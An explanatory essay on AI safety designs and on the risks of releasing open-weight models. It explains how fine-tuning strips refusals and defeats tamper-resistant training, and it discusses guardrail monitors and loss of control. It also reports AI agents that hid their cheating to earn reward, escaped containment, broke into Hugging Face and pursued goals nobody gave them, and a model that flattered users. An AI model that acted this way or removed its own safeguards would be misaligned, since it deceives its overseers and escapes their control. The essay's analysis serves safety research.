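*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) answers many of these objections by requiring less than certainty. It describes a family of designs that share three parts. The table shows how the parts might look for a self-driving car, one of the paper's examples.

| Part | What it does | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain | Roads, weather, other vehicles and the ways people might behave |
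| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | Ranked rules for lawful driving and for avoiding harm |
| Verifier | Produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, that others can check | Evidence that the car will follow the rules in the situations modelled |

The car would also carry monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they do not.

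Dalrymple and colleagues want AI to meet the sort of standard that regulators apply to aircraft and nuclear power plants. They argue that testing alone cannot show that an AI meets it, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. They use bridges to illustrate what theory can add. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of engineering later cut failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

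A guarantee can allow for an imperfect world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and there is a proof that the AI is safe for *n* steps if the model is right. The AI is then safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *ε* is one in a million, this gives 99.9% over a thousand steps but only 37% over a million. To get 99% over a million steps, *ε* would have to be about one in a hundred million. These are lower bounds on safety, since an error in the model need not cause an accident. But an AGI that runs for years takes many steps, so the bound is useless unless the model is almost perfect.

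Goertzel's point about physics is much weaker against this approach. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. Quantum gravity, for instance, seems to make no difference to today's AI. They concede that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data.

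Critics might also say that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate enough world models must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an AI needs only a model good enough to find one plan that works, while a verifier needs one that covers every relevant effect of whatever the AI might do.

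People are especially hard to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an AGI. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and checking that the AI is safe in every case. This could work well for pedestrians but would work less well for people who talk to the AI, because the list would have to include everything it might persuade them to do.

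Goertzel's objection about stating what "safe" means is still serious. Engineers routinely write safety specifications for automated controllers, and Dalrymple and colleagues think it is possible to build a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on so many facts about the world. Developers could use something measurable in place of harm, but a measure that tracks harm in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a powerful AI optimises for it.

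Unpredictability is less of an obstacle. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but a programmer can prove that it will only make legal ones. Similarly, the AI at the core of a Guaranteed Safe system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. Developers could even use a language model built purely for capability, and the whole system would still count as safety-first if they had the guarantee before they let the system act.

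Finding the proofs takes a lot of work even for fairly simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to do most of it, and would train them only on mathematics and computer science so that they learn little about the outside world. People would not have to understand the proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no verifier can correctly label every possible agent "safe" or "unsafe". The proof constructs an agent that runs the verifier on itself, then does something safe if the label is "unsafe" and something unsafe if the label is "safe".

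This rules out a perfect verifier but not a cautious one, which labels an agent "unsafe" unless it can prove otherwise. A cautious verifier is still wrong about the contrary agent, but the error is harmless because the rejected agent would have behaved well. *Pandora's Toolbox* objects that restricting a verifier to certain agents only moves the problem to deciding which agents it works for. But developers do not need a verdict on every possible agent. They can try to build an agent that they can prove safe. However, a cautious verifier will reject many useful systems, perhaps including every system intelligent enough to be an AGI.

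### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has also proposed a more specific design, an AI with no goals of its own. LawZero, the nonprofit he launched to develop it, bases the design on the principle that a system can understand the world without preferring any particular outcome.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call the design Scientist AI. One part, a world model, generates theories that explain the available data. The other, an inference machine, uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. As an invented example, suppose someone asks whether an action will cause harm. The risk is 10% under a theory with a 70% chance of being right, and 90% under a rival theory with a 30% chance. Scientist AI should answer 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90%, or 34%. A system that used only the more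 probable theory would answer 10%.

Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use Scientist AI for research, including on how to build superintelligence more safely. They also want developers to use it as a guardrail on AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was too high.

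Predictions can themselves change the world, as when an election forecast affects the vote. A system that learned to exploit this would be acting like an agent. Bengio and colleagues would therefore keep Scientist AI's training objective independent of real-world interactions. They could also ask it to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist. They expect Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation makes the system more likely to get close to that solution.

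The 2025 paper made its case without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, gives a formal argument, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains in plain terms. The system, now called the Predictor, learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without adopting the writers' aims. Training rewards it for how well its hypotheses explain the data and never for what happens after it answers. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it towards that. The team argues that, under stated conditions, the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is extremely small.

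This argument is more precise than the one from 2025, but it is about a training method and doesn't show whether a large network trained in practice would meet the conditions.

The guarantee also covers only the Predictor, and Bengio's team acknowledge that people could use it as part of an agentic system. Someone could ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and ask again. Everitt and colleagues reported in 2018 that Bostrom and the writer Gwern feared competing organisations would be unable to resist turning a safe tool into an agent, because an agent can do more. A group of tools might also behave like an agent even if none did so alone.

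*AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component, with independent verification and operational controls around it. According to Fortune (2026), Bengio also thinks a technical solution is not enough, because even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands", and LawZero has recruited a prominent board to help with decisions about this risk.

### Biasing the odds

Goertzel and Pitt's alternative is to give up on guarantees and make a friendly AGI more likely. They propose nine techniques:

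1. Give the AGI the capacity to learn ethics through every kind of memory.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction suited to its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable, hierarchical system of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the "Global Brain", their term for the combined network of people, computers and the internet.
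6. Help people with opposed views reach a deep consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Goertzel and Pitt explain how OpenCog could learn ethics through several kinds of memory. Suppose an OpenCog character in a video game grabs a tool from another character, and the human player teaching it scolds it. The character stores the episode and can compare later situations with it. A perceptual interface activates a representation of the other character's distress, much as mirror neurons might in a person. From patterns across many such episodes, OpenCog forms a general belief about taking things and can apply it to new cases using probabilistic logic. It can also reuse behaviour that earned approval, such as asking first. Its habits of attention fade slowly,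 so an early ethical upbringing might help it resist bad influences later.

Goertzel and Pitt would initially bias OpenCog to seek its teacher's approval. This is a weakness in the upbringing because an agent that wants approval also has a reason to hide what its teacher would disapprove of. Similarly, OpenAI's agents apparently learned to hide their cheating because undetected cheating had earned them rewards.

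Goertzel and Pitt would not model OpenCog's goal system on the human one, since people are often unethical and tend to abuse power when nobody oversees them. OpenCog would have a few explicit top goals, derive subgoals from them and spend much of its time pursuing them. The developers would embed each top goal in a network of related concepts, so that if something removed the goal, those concepts could still steer the system in much the same direction. OpenCog would also sometimes act spontaneously, but it could first check whether an action was likely to harm its goals.

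They admit that an AGI might not pursue the goals in its goal system. In the version of OpenCog they were testing in 2012, the top goals included maintaining energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. They had not chosen these goals to promote friendliness, so the experiments could show how goals interact but not whether an AGI with friendly goals would keep them.

Goertzel and Pitt think the effect of their techniques is impossible to quantify. If an AGI would otherwise have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the techniques might reduce it to 9% or to 1%, and those figures would justify very different decisions. In a forum discussion of their paper, the person who posted it doubted that the techniques would work in a hard takeoff, or if there were a large surplus of computing hardware for an AGI to exploit. Goertzel and Pitt partly agree, conceding that a community of AGIs could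 not restrain a member that suddenly became far more powerful than the rest.

Goertzel advises developing AGI sooner because research goes more slowly with today's tools than it will with better ones, so an early start leaves more time to work on ethics. Another commenter observed that this advice suits Goertzel's interests, but that does not refute his reasoning. A better objection is that the code from an early open-source project will still be available when faster hardware arrives, and hasty developers can then use it as a head start.

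Goertzel makes similar claims for Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, which his teams are designing for self-understanding and moral agency. An AGI that could inspect its own goals might notice that they had drifted, and if it was moral it might want to correct them. Showing that Hyperon achieves this aim would require evidence from its behaviour, such as a Hyperon agent that kept its goals through repeated self-modification while outside researchers tried to corrupt them.

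### Altered copies

A proof about a program applies only to that exact program. If someone changes the code or the weights, the altered version may still be safe, but someone has to verify it again to show that it is. Some changes to each of these designs would undermine the case for its safety.

| Design | Changes that would undermine the case for safety |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI | Replacing Friendliness with a different top-level goal |
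| Guaranteed Safe AI | Running the AI without its verifier, or in conditions that the world model does not cover |
| Scientist AI | Rewarding the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, or letting it choose an agent's actions |
| Goertzel and Pitt's techniques | Skipping the ethical teaching, or giving the AGI new top goals |

Anyone with an open-source or open-weight AGI could make changes like these, even without bad intentions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can weaken a language model's safeguards. It adds that a developer cannot take back released weights or make users install a fix. A closed developer can alter its system too, but it can verify the new version before deploying it.

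Goertzel and Pitt recognise that terrorists could use the code of an open AGI project to build something dangerous. They also imagine a conflict between two teams with separate versions of the same code. One team is building an "AGI Nanny", an AI that would watch over humanity and prevent anyone from creating advanced AGI too early. The other is hurrying to launch an AGI that rapidly improves itself.

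Releasing copies of a system that people can run and modify conflicts with safety-first design. Publishing only the design and its proof avoids that conflict and would let outsiders check the proof. They might find a bad assumption in the world model. A careless developer could still build a version without the verifier, but would need the computing power to train it.

Protections outside the AI would survive changes to its weights. A DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens stays safe however anyone modifies the AI that sends it instructions. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose AI chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that have a remote kill switch. Chips that ran only verified AI would go further, but users could no longer modify the AI freely and run the result, and that freedom is much of the point of open release. A commenter on Goertzel and Pitt's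 paper suggested storing an AGI's goals in a shared ledger like Bitcoin's, which no single person could rewrite, but someone with the AGI's code could make a copy that ignored the ledger.

### No working design at the frontier

Nobody has demonstrated any of these designs in an AI as capable as today's best models. The parts of Guaranteed Safe AI that already work are narrow. In 2024, for example, researchers could translate some simple programs from one programming language to another and prove that the two versions did the same thing, but they could not yet do this for programs in general.

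LawZero began with $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first, starting from open-source models, and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund a version at frontier scale. He said a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A small demonstration could therefore support the theory, but it would not protect anyone from frontier agents, which are improving while LawZero seeks funding.

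Closed developers do not have a safety-first design either. Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discusses recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment, cheated on their tasks and worked together towards goals that nobody had given them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed.

The design claim therefore applies to both open and closed projects. A developer that keeps its AGI closed still lacks a safety-first design, but it can restrict the system or switch it off when a problem appears, provided that it notices in time and the system has not already escaped control.

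Tse and colleagues include loss of control in their risk thresholds but not in their list of risks that open release increases, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, releases open models and so has an interest in that conclusion. The available evidence also covers only models far less capable than an AGI that people could not stop. If someone later found a safe design, a closed developer could move all its users to the new system and retire the old one, but people who had already downloaded an unsafe AGI could keep running it.

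## Safeguards on a released model, and testing before release

As long as nobody has a safety-first design that works at the frontier, developers depend on added safeguards. Most of these work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. When someone uses a closed model over the internet, the company can check who they are, screen the request and the answer, and keep a record. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without the company, so these checks do not apply.

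### What stops working after release

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards that developers lose when they publish a model's weights. Tse and colleagues also include the labelling of AI-generated content among these safeguards.

| Safeguard | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who may use the model | Anyone can download a copy |
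| Monitoring | The developer looks for patterns of abuse | The developer cannot see what people do with their copies |
| Filters | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Content labels | The developer adds a watermark or tag to what the model produces | Users can leave the label off |
| Correction and withdrawal | The developer replaces a faulty version for everyone | Existing copies keep working |
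| Trained refusals | The model declines dangerous requests | Users can remove the refusals by fine-tuning |
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the dangerous material | The material is still missing until someone supplies it |

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

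A licence can forbid harmful uses, but a developer will struggle to enforce it without seeing how people use the model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an allegation that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited.

Users find prompts that get around the safeguards on closed models too, and some of the research on removing safeguards used the fine-tuning services that closed developers sell to customers. But a closed developer that notices the problem can block the account or improve its filters.

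Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models also takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced groups. But once one person has removed a model's safeguards, they can share the altered copy with others, who then need less expertise.

### Why refusals are easy to remove

Training a model to refuse mostly changes what it does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study that describes fine-tuning as usually adding a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities. A little more fine-tuning can remove the wrapper.

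OpenAI's researchers confirmed this on their own model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while keeping its scores on general benchmarks. On one test of long written answers about biology, the version with refusals scored zero because it would not answer. After the researchers trained it for harm, it scored above human experts. Some of the gain came from new skill and some from the model no longer refusing.

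Ordinary users also remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable them. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. At most, a developer can make the job so laborious that few people will finish it.

### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Researchers have tried to make safeguards that are built into a model's weights and survive fine-tuning. One method, circuit breaking, trains a model so that harmful material scrambles the network's internal activity, while the model processes harmless material as before. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the network's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

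O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, with and without latent adversarial training, on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Both versions suppressed hazardous biology well when the attacker could only write prompts, but they quickly failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless Wikipedia text. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could therefore disable the safeguard without meaning to.

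O'Brien and colleagues left out another method, TAR, because it takes a lot of computing power and is delicate to run. Earlier tests had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. In the studies they reviewed, attackers could consistently undo existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and often fewer. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of text.

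Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a method called MaxEnt on a model with 800 million parameters. It trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about what comes next in text on a forbidden subject. The model became bad at the subject, but fine-tuning mostly reversed this with only about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a few long novels.

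### Filtering the training data

Since knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents about hazardous biology from the training data.

They used another language model to draw up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 biology papers. Any document with at least two of these terms was treated as suspect. The strictest filter removed all suspect documents, which made up about 8% of the main training data. A milder version ran some of them through a small classifier, a model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and used the results to choose which to keep. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

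To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless topics close to those a weapon-maker would need. A model could get 46% of the original questions right by always picking the longest of the four answers. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

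The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning far better than models with other safeguards. After up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, they still contained much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. This was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other safeguards had withstood.

But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could run a far larger attack, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. The models were also small and weak by 2025 standards, so the experiment cannot show how much filtering a frontier model would need.

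Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the right paper's abstract. Filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but all the defences failed when the model was both fine-tuned and given the text.

A person who can find the abstract can read it without the model, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The questions only required the model to pick out a stated fact. They didn't test how much a filtered model could help someone with a paper too difficult for them, which is the help an amateur would need.

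O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones, by training models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. This did not clearly strengthen the safeguard, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology gave the models enough familiarity with the subject to guess well.

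OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. This shows that a developer can filter its data with little benefit. It does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because gpt-oss could still learn from the biology data that remained.

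### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering a model's training data withholds the removed knowledge from every user, including vaccine researchers. To offer versions with and without that knowledge, a developer would have to train two models. Roland and colleagues, a team from the company AE Studio with collaborators including an Anthropic researcher, propose a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that produces both versions from one training run.

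GRAM adds small extra modules to each layer of the network, one for each hazardous subject. The main network learns as usual from general text. The virology module learns from all virology text, while the main network learns from only some of it. In the main experiment, which used an 800-million-parameter model, the main network learned from about half of the batches of hazardous text. Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the module. The developer could delete that module before publishing the weights and keep it in a closed version for vetted laboratories.

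Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio:

**compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the modified model on a subject ÷ the ordinary model's full training**

A ratio of 1 means the modified model predicts text on the topic as well as a fully trained ordinary model. The ideal ratio for a removed topic is 0. In a first test on children's stories with a 26-million-parameter model, topics that the researchers kept scored 0.95 on average, against 0.96 for filtering. When they kept stories about alien encounters and removed stories about deadlines, the removed topic scored 0.61, against 0.65 for filtering. Both figures are well above zero because stories about deadlines share most of their language with other stories.

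The 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Switching each one on or off gives 16 versions of the model. GRAM removed subjects and resisted a small fine-tuning attack about as well as filtering did.

GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. The removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, where lower is better. This matters because no developer can label billions of documents perfectly. Roland and colleagues think that once a module has specialised in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject.

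The researchers repeated the experiment on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* concludes that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as the models grew. But the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same amount of text, so the attack became smaller relative to the model's training. An attacker who used more text on larger models might do better.

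Nobody has tested GRAM at frontier scale or after the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. All its results concern how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to what the model can help someone do. Anthropic has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents. Much hazardous biology fits this description. A model trained without documents on how a particular virus became more transmissible can still write letters, do arithmetic and pass a school biology test.

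Hacking relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Finding a flaw in a program means reading the code and working out what it does in circumstances its author overlooked, which programmers also do when they fix bugs. A developer that removed everything that teaches this skill from the training data would ruin the model as a programming assistant. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security.

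GLM-5.3, a recent model from the Chinese company Z.AI, fits this explanation. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company used only fine-tuning to improve GLM-5.2 at coding and carrying out long tasks. The resulting model was also better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity from their models, which is weak evidence that anyone can remove a model's ability to hack. Their cybersecurity data consisted of research papers, and the main network still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The model became worse at predicting those papers, but the researchers did not test whether it became worse at breaking into computers.

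### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

If a determined user can undo most safeguards, testing a model with its safeguards in place is a poor guide to what people could do with it after release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore tried to make test versions of it as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They removed the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained one version further on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges.

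The researchers compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to account for users who get around its safeguards. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The altered gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. gpt-oss did worse than o3 at hacking.

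Wallace and colleagues then compared the version of gpt-oss altered for harm with open-weight models that anyone could already download. It was generally the best at biology, but not by much. On the SecureBio tests it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

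The marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss is roughly how much more it could help an attacker than existing open models could. If DeepSeek R1 could already give an attacker nearly the same help, withholding gpt-oss would have prevented little harm.

The comparison was not quite fair, since OpenAI gave only its own model, gpt-oss, the harmful training. The same training would probably have improved the other open models too. If so, gpt-oss added less risk beyond those models than the tests suggest, because they were already more dangerous than they looked.

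### How small margins add up

Suppose an open model would seriously help an amateur weapon-maker once it scored 60 points on some test, and the best open model now scores 40. Developers agree to publish a new model only if it scores no more than 4 points above the best open model. Because each release can raise the baseline for the next, the best open model could score 60 after five releases without any developer breaking the rule.

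These numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. Marginal risk is the right measure for one developer deciding whether to release one model, because withholding a model that adds no risk does not make anyone safer. It is a poor rule for a whole industry because it sets no point at which developers should stop releasing models.

A fixed limit solves this. OpenAI also used one, by checking that gpt-oss stayed below o3 and therefore below OpenAI's High level. A developer that relied only on the comparison with other open models would have no such limit. Tse and colleagues want stricter limits for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a closed developer's filters and monitoring can reduce the risk somewhat if a test has missed something.

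### What GLM-5.2 does as released

In 2026, the safety nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, as people would download it, whereas OpenAI's test measured what an expert could turn a model into. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by only a few months on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

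CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concluded in its full assessment that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, also placed it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks. Z.AI had published no results of its own on hacking benchmarks.

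GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks. This matters less for experts, who could have removed refusals themselves, but refusals are a real obstacle for someone who can't fine-tune a model or find an altered copy. Some of the tasks were dual-use, so a model that refused them all would also turn away people with good reasons to ask. But the tasks also included offensive hacking, which makes refusing nothing hard to defend.

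The two evaluations also show why refusal rates are a bad way to compare the worst that models could do. As released, gpt-oss refused many dangerous requests and GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's. A competent attacker who fine-tuned both would remove that difference, and only the models' capabilities would then matter.

### Who has to test before release

The law in 2026 mostly requires developers to explain how they manage risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that governments had so far largely enforced transparency about biological, nuclear and hacking risks, without prescribing particular technical measures.

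In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting rules for developers of advanced AI, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That July, Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable federal rules specifically for open-weight models. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern and reduce risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, and in July 2026 he said the Trump administration had moved in that direction. Two months later, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what the government should do about open weights had still received "surprisingly little attention".

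The European Union's AI Act imposes documentation and transparency duties on developers of general-purpose models. As adopted in 2024, it also requires developers to evaluate models it classes as posing "systemic risk", including by adversarial testing, even if they publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. Because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model after release, the code encourages them to focus on safeguards before release and on warning the people who will build on the model.

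China's 2023 rules for generative AI services cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues reviewed the rules in 2025 and found that they dealt mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, with less emphasis on testing advanced models for unexpected behaviour. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards body, now recommends clearer rules on prohibited uses and on developers' security obligations, but this recommendation does not oblige anyone to test models.

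A government can also test a model after its release, but if the weights are open, the results come too late to change the decision to release them. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, when the model could already have been downloaded for three weeks.

Many developers have promised to test their models voluntarily. Their safety policies usually commit them to specific protections if a model crosses a threshold, and nearly all published policies cover hacking and weapons of mass destruction. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing because of the model's hacking skill, although by late September Hedlin counted GLM-5.3 among the leading open-weight models. Such a delay helps only if the developer is willing to keep the weights private when the results are bad.

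Even careful testing cannot assure a developer that its model is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. The same month, Anthropic said that after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can still restrict Opus 4.6 if that turns out to be true, but the developer of an open-weight model faces the same uncertainty and cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

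### Misuse and loss of control

Nearly all of these experiments are about misuse. They show clearly that people can remove most safeguards from an open-weight model, but they are weaker evidence of how much harm would follow. A model that answers WMDP-Bio questions has some of the background knowledge for making a weapon, but it may not be able to get an amateur through months of laboratory work. An existential catastrophe would also take much more than one successful amateur.

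The same experiments are poor evidence about loss of control, because a model without refusals is more obedient to its user. Self-improvement is one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks, but the company left it out of its harmful fine-tuning of gpt-oss because it thought the model was far below the High level for that danger.

Filtering training data would probably do little to correct bad goals. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on precise facts. Other researchers found that models trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour, perhaps because a model has to understand such behaviour to avoid it. If that is right, removing every description of a deceptive AI from the data would not reliably produce an honest model.

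Missing knowledge could still limit what an AI with bad goals could do. An AI that knows nothing about engineering viruses cannot easily make one unless it can look up how. But an AI trying to escape human control would probably find hacking more useful than virology, and knowledge of hacking is much harder to filter out of training data.

Of the safeguards lost on release, the ability to withdraw a model matters most for loss of control. When a new version of GPT-4o unintentionally began encouraging self-harm, its developers fixed the problem by withdrawing that version. The developer of an open-weight AGI could not withdraw a faulty version. This argument is based on how open release works, and nobody has yet seen the problem arise with a model powerful enough to resist its users. Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that open weights make loss of control worse, but neither OpenAI's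 test of gpt-oss nor the filtering experiments looked for any.

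## Many developers, and the least cautious of them

A developer that keeps a model private can test it for as long as it likes. Once it publishes the model, everyone who downloads a copy decides separately whether to run it. People were making this argument about AGI in online forums by about 2010. One commenter wrote that publishing the source code of a nearly finished AGI would let people launch it as well as check it for errors. Some might change its goals first, and the hastiest of them would decide the outcome for everyone. The commenter preferred showing the code only to trustworthy people, in a place where they could not copy it, but considered even that risky because spies and attackers would then know that the AGI existed.

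### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The blogger Scott Alexander developed the argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), his response to the founding of OpenAI. Its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had promised to make whatever it developed available to everyone. When the journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman answered that many AIs, mostly used by well-meaning people, would stop the occasional bad actor.

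Alexander thought this was the wrong doctor to worry about, because anyone who could control the first superintelligence would already have done better than he expected. He imagined a race between two others. Dr. Good will test his AI until he is confident it is safe. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and he will win a fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would see the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to finish testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his work before testing it, Dr. Amoral, or whoever is "the most careless person in the world", can download it and switch it on before Dr. Good knows whether it is safe.

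Alexander's argument assumes a hard takeoff and an AI that is difficult to control. If AI improves slowly and does what its users want, he agreed that openness could stop one owner from gaining too much power. If it improves quickly but stays obedient, Dr. Evil becomes a real danger, which is another reason not to publish. Alexander said little about AI that improves gradually but is hard to control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face are a small example. With such an AI, a careless launch would do damage, but people might be able to stop the AI and learn from the failure.

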